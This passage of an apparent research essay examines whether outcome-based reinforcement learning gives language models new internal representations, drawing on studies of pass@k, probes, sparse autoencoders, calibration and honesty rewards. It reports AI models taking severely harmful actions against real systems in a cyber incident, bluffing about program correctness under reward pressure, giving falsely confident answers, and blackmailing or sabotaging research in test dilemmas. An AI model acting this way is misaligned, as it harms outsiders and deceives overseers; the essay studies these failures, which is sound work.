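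The company restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Several times during the incident, Mythos 5 responded to signs that the systems were real by noting that its next step would work whether or not they were.

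That remark is correct about the exercise, which is why success there couldn't give a state the content "this is a simulation". Actions aimed at the exercise's goal succeed under the same conditions whether or not it is a simulation. The difference matters only to an agent that also has another goal, such as not harming outsiders. Mythos 5 did stop in the end, so it may have had such a goal and a state that registered the difference, but with little influence on its actions. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to interpret. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, and it was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission.

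Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement was true in the copy, unlike in the original incident, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

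## Whether outcome training creates new representations

If training rewarded a model for treating real and simulated suppliers differently, the model would need an internal state that distinguishes them. Training might create a new state or lead the model to use one it had already learned from text. Researchers disagree about which usually happens. On the reweighting view, outcome training makes a model use its existing abilities more often. On the creation view, it can also produce abilities, and perhaps internal states, that the base model lacked.

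### Giving the base model more attempts

The reweighting view largely goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after outcome training. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model with a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt has a chance 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it at least once in k attempts, so a 1% chance on one attempt becomes 92% over 256.

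An imagined test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After outcome training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual problems, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

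With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest school word problems that each model had solved. The base model's working was sound at least once for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model's for 23 of its 25. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

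The measure can detect new abilities. A model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a stronger model's solutions, outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

Still, a base model's failure in 256 attempts doesn't show that it could never succeed. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability. They propose asking instead what a model can produce in practice with a limited budget, and they call this its accessible support. Training elicits a capability if it makes responses within this support more likely, and creates one if it extends the support. Whether training counts as creating a capability can therefore depend on the budget.

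They also give "reweighting" an exact meaning. Suppose training maximises reward but penalises drift from the base model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability in the base model) × e^(R/β)

where R is the response's reward. If success earns 1 and failure 0, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A 1% chance of success becomes more than 99%, a chance of one in a million becomes about 2%, and a chance of zero stays at zero.

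This formula describes only the responses, and leaves out what produces them. A real model has to favour correct answers on new problems without being told which responses would earn the reward. Something inside the model must make it favour them, and that could be new even if the base model occasionally wrote all the same answers. So although pass@k is good evidence of what a model can produce, it is poor evidence of whether training has given the model new internal states.

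### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the points in a response where training makes a difference. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with outcome rewards 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each. At every token, a program compared the two models' top choices. If they differed, it used the trained model's token, and otherwise it let the base model continue.

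| How the response was written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%). The trained model's usual first word, "Alright", alone recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

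These results support the idea that the base model can already do most of what the task requires. But 4% of an average response of 6,217 tokens is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The responses were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

The experiment also counts against a simple form of reweighting, in which training only makes the base model's likely responses likelier. Zhang and colleagues tried to produce this effect without training, by changing how they sampled from the base model. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. At some points, the trained model must therefore favor different continuations from the base model, and which ones it favors depends on all the preceding text. Swapping tokens doesn't show which internal states determine this.

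In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) intervened on the base model's activations instead. They sorted the trained models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then generated the answers. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, a program used the trained model's activations to choose which vector to add.

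Across four models trained with outcome rewards, this method recovered about 76% of the gain on average, while adding vectors at only about 5–12% of tokens. Across four models trained by distillation, it recovered 11%. For the largest model trained with rewards, the share recovered varied with the test. On school word problems, the base model scored 69.5%, the combination 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. On harder problems, they scored 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%.

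The result depended on both the kind of step chosen and the vectors used. In two of the models, choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse.

They conclude that outcome training mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has. That is a reasonable reading, but the choice of when to use them came from the trained model and could depend on states that the base model lacks. The researchers also adjusted the vectors to reproduce the trained model's choices, so a vector that can make the base model check its work needn't match a state that the base model ever enters by itself.

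### Following internal states through training

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked how well mistakes could be detected from a model's activations as it trained. They studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, during training on school word problems. They inserted mistakes into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and at each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect them. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random example with a mistake above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

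The model's accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probe's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend. To show that the method could detect change, Bangera and Gupta trained other probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. These scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer, but close to 0.5 at the intermediate steps. Training had evidently changed the activations near the answer, but not the model's ability to register arithmetic mistakes.

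Unlike Yue and colleagues, they found that pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three of the 128 problems tested. The study's main weakness is that there was little change to explain. The first checkpoint already had 200 steps of outcome training, accuracy then rose by only 3.3 points, and a model trained on a lot of arithmetic can probably detect a wrong sum without outcome rewards.

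The gains were much larger in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), a study of noughts and crosses. Before outcome training, the models chose the best move at most 8% of the time, even when forced to use the right answer format. After training, they chose it between 27% and 76% of the time. Probes on the base model's activations already identified perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. They were less good at identifying the strategic situation, such as a need to block, or which boards were rotations or reflections of each other. Training changed the probes' scores on these last two tasks by less than 0.01.

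The prominence of each kind of information did change. In a middle layer of the best model, the separation between boards by game progress became about 8.5 times as strong on the researchers' measure, while the separation by whose turn it was fell to about a seventeenth of its earlier strength.

However, the prominent information didn't necessarily determine the move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board to the other. Copying them in a late layer made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Copying them in three earlier layers had no effect on the moves. A probe can therefore find information in a layer even if changing it there doesn't affect behaviour.

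The negative results cover only the concepts that the researchers tested, and only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and much larger models with far more outcome training may develop differently. But the study shows that a model can get much better at a task while the information that probes can find stays the same.

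### Features that appear late in training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* provides some of the best evidence for new internal states. The researchers followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 29 checkpoints using a sparse autoencoder, a program that describes each pattern of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 24,576. Thirteen features had scores near zero at the start and much higher scores late in training.

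The score measures how concentrated a feature's activity is on words typical of reasoning. A feature equally active on other words could also score near zero, so a low early score doesn't prove the feature was absent. The researchers also built the dictionary from the final checkpoint, so it is better suited to describing the trained model than the base model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a fairer method, which trains one dictionary on activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints together, then keeps it fixed. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one might not match feature 500 in another. Even in a shared dictionary, a feature is only a direction in the space of possible activations, and that direction exists before training. Training creates a new state only if the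 model starts producing activity in that direction and using it.

New features also don't always make a model better. Training on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features that didn't emerge with easier problems. Training on easy problems produced five features unique to that level, and training on medium problems produced four. But the model trained on the hardest problems scored 5.75 points lower on average than a model trained on problems of every difficulty, while the model trained on medium problems scored slightly higher than that model. The extra features may have encoded shortcuts, or superficial patterns such as the letters that name points in geometry.

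### Learning what the base model could not do

Training can make a model reliable at tasks it had almost no chance of solving before. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model had to write programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, for example by accepting any tape that contains green, green, red, blue, blue in that order. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model couldn't have learned it from its training text. The base model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures suggest that its average chance of success was below about one in 4,000.

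Rewarding only complete solutions did not improve the model, because it produced none to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles when given enough attempts.

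By Li and Liu's definition, this counts as creating a capability, at least for a budget of 128 attempts. It also shows that such a change could fail to appear in a short training run. But the method failed on a harder type of puzzle, where the model never found a complete solution, even with partial credit. In a separate experiment on simulating bouncing balls, the model learned six types of problem and then solved 60–70% of problems that combined them in new ways. It solved almost none that required a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball would repeat its path forever.

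A model may gain a new capability by combining representations it already has. In another experiment with the tape puzzles, Sun and colleagues gave the model easier puzzles first. Practice at matching patterns of colours led to success on the harder puzzles, but practice at reading colours as binary digits did not, although the two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally difficult. This suggests that the model was building on a related skill. The experiment measured success but not activations, so it doesn't show whether the new skill involved new states or a new arrangement of existing ones.

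He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether learning single operations is enough for a model to carry out sequences of them. They trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences in which each operation started from the result of the last. The models trained on sequences also did well on single operations, but those trained on single operations often gained little on sequences.

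One reason is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time will complete 30 in a row only 55% of the time. It also has to work from intermediate results that may never have come up when it practiced single operations. The gap was widest on tasks that required combining results from separate branches of a calculation. Even the models trained on whole tasks did much worse at these as the problems got longer. The three models tested had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

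In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems made by joining existing ones. A simple example would be: "Let X be the sum of the primes below 20, and let Y be 69 less than X. What is 7 × Y?" The model gets the reward for answering 56, but it normally has to find 77 and 8 first. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 16.6% after ordinary outcome training, 20.2% after training on joined pairs, and 26.3% after training in stages from single problems to pairs and then to groups of three. Models of up to 30 billion parameters also improved.

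This study also examined behaviour, but joined problems matter for success semantics because the model uses intermediate results to solve further problems. If a state that represents 77 helps solve many different second problems, as well as the one about primes, those successes narrow down what the state represents. This can happen whether training created the state or it already existed.

### New content in an old state

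Suppose a base model has a state, E, that occurs when a step in a calculation looks wrong. Writers often correct themselves at such points, so E makes the model predict a word like "Wait". After outcome training, E also makes the model discard the step and try another method. This helps if the step was wrong, but it can spoil a correct solution. E still occurs after exactly the same steps, as we might expect from the flat probe scores.

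Suppose a step is correct but unusual, and E occurs because writers often pause at such steps to check what they have done. E is then true if it means "the writer is about to stop and check" but false if it means "this step is wrong". The same activation, caused in the same way, could therefore be true before training and false afterwards.

Whether its content really changes depends on what gives a state its content:

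| What fixes the content of E | In the base model | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| What would make actions based on E succeed | The writer is about to stop and check | This step is wrong |
| What training has selected E for | The writer is about to stop and check | This step is wrong, if rewards strengthened E's influence because it helped to find mistakes |
| What formed E in the first place | Whatever E was originally about | The same as before |

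The first row is Whyte's theory, with accurate prediction standing in for a satisfied desire in the base model. On this theory, a vehicle can gain new content without changing, much as a boulder can become a boundary marker when villagers start to use it as one. E likewise stays the same, but its effect on the model's later processing has changed. Venhoff and colleagues' claim that training teaches a model when to use its abilities would therefore be compatible with a change in content.

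Whyte's theory doesn't require the reward itself to cause the change. If E already led the base model to discard bad steps when given a problem, E could mean "this step is wrong" before the first reward, provided the goal in the prompt counted as a desire. Training would then only make the model act on E more often. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

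The view in the second row, which resembles those of Dretske and of Coelho Mollo and Millière, gives reward a part in fixing content, but it requires that E helped cause the rewarded successes, not just that E occurred during them. The view also has trouble with a state that already worked perfectly, because training might never have strengthened that state's influence. A defender would have to say that training *would* have weakened that influence if the state had been misleading.

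Both views leave open whether E is about the mistake or about what the verifier will reject. They also have to account for E's earlier role in predicting text, because the trained model still produces ordinary text. If E guides both predictions and corrections, it may have two contents, or no definite content where the two uses conflict.

There is a good argument for the view in the third row, that E was already about mistakes before training with reward gave it a use. Discarding steps when E occurred would not have earned more reward unless E already tended to occur after mistakes. But E also carried information about unusual wording and about what writers do next, so carrying information about mistakes isn't enough to make it about mistakes. Similarly, a frog's state isn't about small dark things just because it responds to them. A defender of the view needs some other fact about how E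 formed to show that it was about mistakes rather than one of these other things. If there is no such fact, the way the model now uses E seems a better guide to what E is about.

Whether training creates new representations matters most on the third view, which holds that only new states can get their content from outcome rewards. The late-emerging features might be such states. The skill that Sun and colleagues' model learned might not be, since a new arrangement of old states could get its content from the contents of its parts. The third view also needs a rule for when a state counts as new. Every update changes the weights a little, and training might gradually make E respond to mistakes that writers usually miss. If a state stays the same only while it responds to the same things, E would at some point become a different state, and its content could be new too.

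If content is fixed when a state forms, Bangera and Gupta's flat probe scores are evidence that rewards added nothing to what the model's states represent about arithmetic mistakes. The scores don't show whether rewards added anything if content depends on use, because the probes measured what the activations contained and not what the model did with them.

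## From checked tasks to unchecked claims

Suppose that success does fix content in code and mathematics, so that E, the state that makes a trained model discard a step and try again, means "this step is wrong". The same model also answers questions about history, ethics and itself. Most of what it writes there consists of unchecked claims, on matters for which no verifier scored it in training. Content from the checked tasks might reach such claims in three ways:

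| What carries the content over | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A shared state | A state that guides the model in checked tasks also guides what it does with the unchecked claim | E makes the model correct a false sentence about Napoleon |
| A premise | The claim affects an answer that a verifier checks | The date of a battle, in a sum about dates |
| Familiar parts | Each part of the claim has content from checked tasks, and the model combines the parts as usual | "Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" |

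### False claims with definite content

If a model dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, its claim is false only because it is about that battle and that year. The claim therefore has a truth condition, so the mistake is no evidence that content failed to carry over from checked tasks to unchecked claims. Accuracy is equally weak evidence that content did carry over, since a base model can write "1066" just because writers usually give that date.

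We can learn more from how a model uses a claim. If it relies on the date to work out how old William was at the battle, and gives up the date when shown a chronicle that contradicts it, it is treating the claim as one about when the battle happened. We can also learn from a pattern of errors. If all of a model's dates were seven or eight years too early, it might be using the Ethiopian calendar, in which case its claims would be true.

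### One state for two subjects

Suppose the model writes that Napoleon died on Elba, E occurs, and the model changes "Elba" to "Saint Helena". If this is the same E that rewards strengthened in mathematics, its content may have carried over. The rewards don't determine whether it did, because "this is a mathematical mistake" fits every rewarded attempt as well as "this is a mistake" does. On Whyte's theory, E can have the wider content if the user wants an accurate biography, but then that content depends on the goal in the prompt rather than on past rewards. On a theory that bases content on past selection, training has selected E only for catching mathematical mistakes, just as it selected the shopping agent's state only for tracking a simulator.

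There is good evidence that some internal states respond to truth in both arithmetic and geography. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe to separate true sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, from false ones, then tested it on sentences about which country a city is in. The probe scored 0.96 on average, where guessing would score 0.5, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Without that question, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was already trained, so the result doesn't show whether rewards contributed to the overlap.

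*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covered more subjects. In a larger Llama model, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. The ethical examples are actions that people generally approve or disapprove of, such as telling a jury the correct information. The probe could therefore be detecting what people approve of, which may not be what is right.

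Probes trained on other kinds of truth did poorly at detecting flattery, scoring only about 0.55. Ying and colleagues tested them on cases where the model abandoned its own answer to a science question because a user who claimed to have a PhD preferred another. A probe trained on four of the five kinds scored 0.74 in the base model but 0.62 after later training, so training can also make a probe transfer less well from one kind of truth to another.

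Success semantics also requires the model to *use* the shared state. Ying and colleagues tested this in a smaller model by adding directions to its activations as it answered factual questions. Most directions specific to one subject slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, but the direction common to all the subjects slightly reduced it. Researchers may therefore be able to read the most general state even though the model doesn't act on it. If so, that state couldn't carry content from one subject to another as the theory requires.

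### Premises of checked answers

Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the Battle of Hastings and the sealing of Magna Carta. It writes that the dates are 1066 and 1215, and answers 149. The verifier checks only the 149, but the answer depends on both dates. If the model had put both events a year later, it would still have got 149. A question about whether the year of Magna Carta is divisible by five would expose the shift, because 1215 is and 1216 isn't. Many such questions can narrow down the content of a claim that no verifier checks directly. But they can't distinguish "Magna Carta dates from 1215" from "the sources say 1215", because the verifier's stored answers come from those sources.

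Now suppose the model adds that King Henry sealed the charter. King John sealed it, but the subtraction doesn't depend on the king, so the false sentence earns the same reward as the dates. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with rewarding answers to factual questions.

Even a relevant written premise may not affect a model's answer, because outcome training often makes the answer depend less on the written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The premises it actually uses may be internal states that never appear in the text.

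This way of extending content from checked tasks to unchecked claims works better for claims about history than for claims about ethics, because a checked answer can depend on what a code of conduct requires but hardly ever depends on whether the code is right.

### New sentences from familiar parts

Poulis and colleagues' test sentences include the claim that exactly two of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. Suppose no verifier scored this sentence, but the model has been rewarded for counting things in lists and for planning trips that depended on where cities were. On Blackburn's approach, its states for "two", "Munich" and "Germany" could get their content from those successes. The new sentence would then have a definite truth condition the first time the model wrote it. This approach also helps explain how beliefs that never guide action, such as most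 beliefs about the distant past, can have truth conditions.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes for truth work badly on such sentences. A probe trained on single facts about cities also worked on sentences that joined two facts with "and", but not on sentences that required counting over five cities. Even a probe trained on counts over two cities scored only 0.57 on counts over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on counts over five.

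I don't think this apparent failure to combine parts tells us much about meaning. The probes test whether the model has worked out if the sentence is true, but a reader understands the sentence before counting the German cities. A better test would be to replace the model's state for "Munich" with its state for "Madrid" and see whether its count of German cities falls by one.

Composition fails when checked tasks give one part of a claim the wrong content. A model trained on code and mathematics has often been rewarded for recognising when an answer is wrong. If it then writes that lying to a jury is wrong, it isn't saying that the lie contains an error. Rewards for correct answers can't have given "wrong" its moral meaning, so if the model's sentence has that meaning, the meaning must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the people who wrote its training text.

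### Confidence outside the checked tasks

"I'm 90% sure" is a claim the model makes about itself, and an ordinary outcome reward doesn't check it. To study what happens to such claims, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from about two-thirds of them. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another was also rewarded for stating its confidence accurately. They tested both versions on these questions and on six other sets covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge.

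The calibration error below is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

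Rewarding correct answers made the model's confidence less reliable on the other tests. When the training task was mathematics, the error on other subjects also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49. Confidence can become less reliable within mathematics too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 during such training, while its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

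Damani and colleagues also say that ordinary outcome rewards often lead models to give more false answers in other subjects. They base this on earlier studies, since accuracy on the other tests didn't fall in their own experiments. But false answers can increase without accuracy falling. A model that gives 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 replies of "I don't know" has the same accuracy as one that gives 50 right and 50 wrong. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that this kind of training can turn abstentions into confident answers.

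These figures concern reliability. A model that is 95% sure of a false date is still making a claim about that date. The design of the second reward does bear on content, however, because it makes success depend on whether the stated confidence is right:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 60%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24, or 0.36. If it says 100%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. In general, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If the reward depended only on how accurate the stated confidence was, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and saying 0%.

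This reward gives "I'm 60% sure" its own success condition, so a claim about the model itself is now checked. The calibration error of 0.21 on the other tests shows that the model's use of such claims only partly carried over.

### When a reward teaches bluffing

Some training setups reward a claim without checking it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) had models judge whether a program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the program would fail, and it received a reward of r if the program did fail. A model that answered "correct" always received a reward of b, because tests can't prove that a program is correct.

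Suppose a share p of the model's counterexamples work. On a buggy program, trying to find a counterexample brings an average reward of pr, while answering "correct" brings a certain reward of b. Training should therefore favour the bluff when b is greater than pr. One of the models had a p of 0.735, so if r is 1, training should favour bluffing when b is above 0.735.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the honest answer nearly gone. Below 1, a model could still recover if training improved its evidence fast enough for honesty to become the better-rewarded choice. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, the model stayed honest in five when a checker graded its evidence, and in none when it was rewarded at random at a rate that initially matched the checker's. Too large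 a reward for "buggy" led to false reports. When pr/b was 3, the two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

In the mathematics task, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer received a penalty, and the safe answer, "I don't know", earned 0. By the same comparison, a model that is right 70% of the time should start saying "I don't know" once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. Whether the model says it knows would then depend as much on the size of the penalty as on what it knows.

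One of Bottman and Oblomkov's results bears on content. In the logic puzzles, models had to say whether a goal followed from some facts and rules, and ten models had learned to say that it did when it didn't. A probe fitted before the outcome training still separated the two kinds of puzzle in all ten, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99. But the activations had shifted, so at its original cutoff the probe misclassified most of the puzzles whose goal didn't follow, in line with the models' answers. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth and had stopped reporting it. That is plausible, although a probe can also find information that a model no longer uses.

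The experiment is a problem for anyone who wants to derive content from reward alone. A model earned b for saying without proof that the goal followed, whether or not it did. If earning the reward were the only measure of success, this answer would succeed either way, so it couldn't be false and the models wouldn't have been bluffing. We can call it a bluff only because the answer already had a meaning from another source, such as the prompt or earlier training.

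### Stated beliefs and actions

A model can also say one thing and act on another. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as finding an object under one of four cups. Before each action, the agent listed the answers that were still possible. After finding nothing under cups 1 and 3, it might write "cups 2, 4" and then guess cup 4, although its instructions were to answer only when it had enough evidence. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several possible answers, the untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns.

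An outcome reward can't correct this, because lucky guesses earn it too. Sin and colleagues instead used the simulator to compute which answers the evidence left open. In the example, lifting another cup would score 0, while guessing would score about −7.4 even if the guess was right. The reward didn't depend on what the agent wrote about its beliefs.

After training, agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. They still gave 44–46% of their answers too early, down from 76–87%, so they hadn't just become reluctant to answer. Presumably they often wrote down a single answer too soon and then acted on it. Their accuracy rose by 17.1% on average because they gathered enough evidence more often, but overall their lists of possible answers were no more consistently exact than before.

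The change in how the agents used their lists matters more for content than the gain in accuracy does. On success semantics, a list that makes no difference to what an agent does is unlikely to state its beliefs. After training, the list corresponded closely to the agent's decisions, even though it was no more accurate. The written list may have guided the agent, or an earlier internal state may have produced both the list and the action. Either way, we now have better reason to think that some state behind the list is about where the object could be.

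### Checking more of what a model says

Another approach is to check the claims that verifiers currently miss. Fan and colleagues score each sentence by how often the two things it mentions occur near each other in Wikipedia. A pair that never occurs together scores −0.2, and a pair that occurs together at least 20 times scores +0.1. In a hand-checked sample of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. Training with these scores and a reward for correct final answers improved accuracy for all six models on all five tests of factual knowledge, although the share of supported facts in one model's reasoning rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%.

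The count ignores how the sentence relates the two things, so "Gödel proved arithmetic incomplete" scores the same as "Gödel denied that arithmetic is incomplete". In the imagined corpus where 80 writers credit Peano and 20 credit Gödel, sentences crediting either man would get the top score. The method makes answers more reliable on average, but the reward still depends on a fact about text, as it did for the base model.

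Tang and colleagues don't use a verifier. They reward a model for reasoning that raises the probability it assigns to a reference answer, which lets them train on long proofs. Success again depends on predicting a text, so a mistake in the reference would count as part of the right answer.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) computed the reward from the model's own activations. They asked Gemma-3-12B-IT questions on subjects including biology, law and history, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check its claims with web searches. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it, and other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections.

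The full system made 58% fewer false claims. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the study, only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from the corrections, including their effect on what the model wrote next. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't raise its score by changing the activations the probes read.

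This shows that Gemma's activations carry usable information about whether its claims on these subjects are true. But the rewards can't have made those activations informative in the first place, because the probes relied on them before the training began. The rewards were linked to the world through web pages, Gemini's verdicts and a probe, so the condition that best fits them is that the probe will score the claim favorably.

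### How far training carries over

Alignment training gives some idea of how often what a model learns in one kind of situation affects its behaviour in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding responses that explained the AI's reasons reduced it to about 3%. But training on cases this close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

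A different set of examples, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. It matched the best results from the similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. We would expect this if one state guides both the model's advice and its own actions, although the experiment measured only behaviour. In another experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

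Opinions differ on how typical such successes are. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a new benchmark, in audits and on larger models. Lindsey, however, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. All this work is only indirect evidence about the content of beliefs, because it concerns behaviour and because most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments trained models to imitate examples. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a state which works in one kind of task will play the same role in all others.

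What a model learns from training may also depend on the documents it was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training them on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. The models ended up with different values. If outcome rewards work in a similar way, E could come to mark mistakes of every kind in one model and only mathematical mistakes in another, even though both had earned the same rewards.
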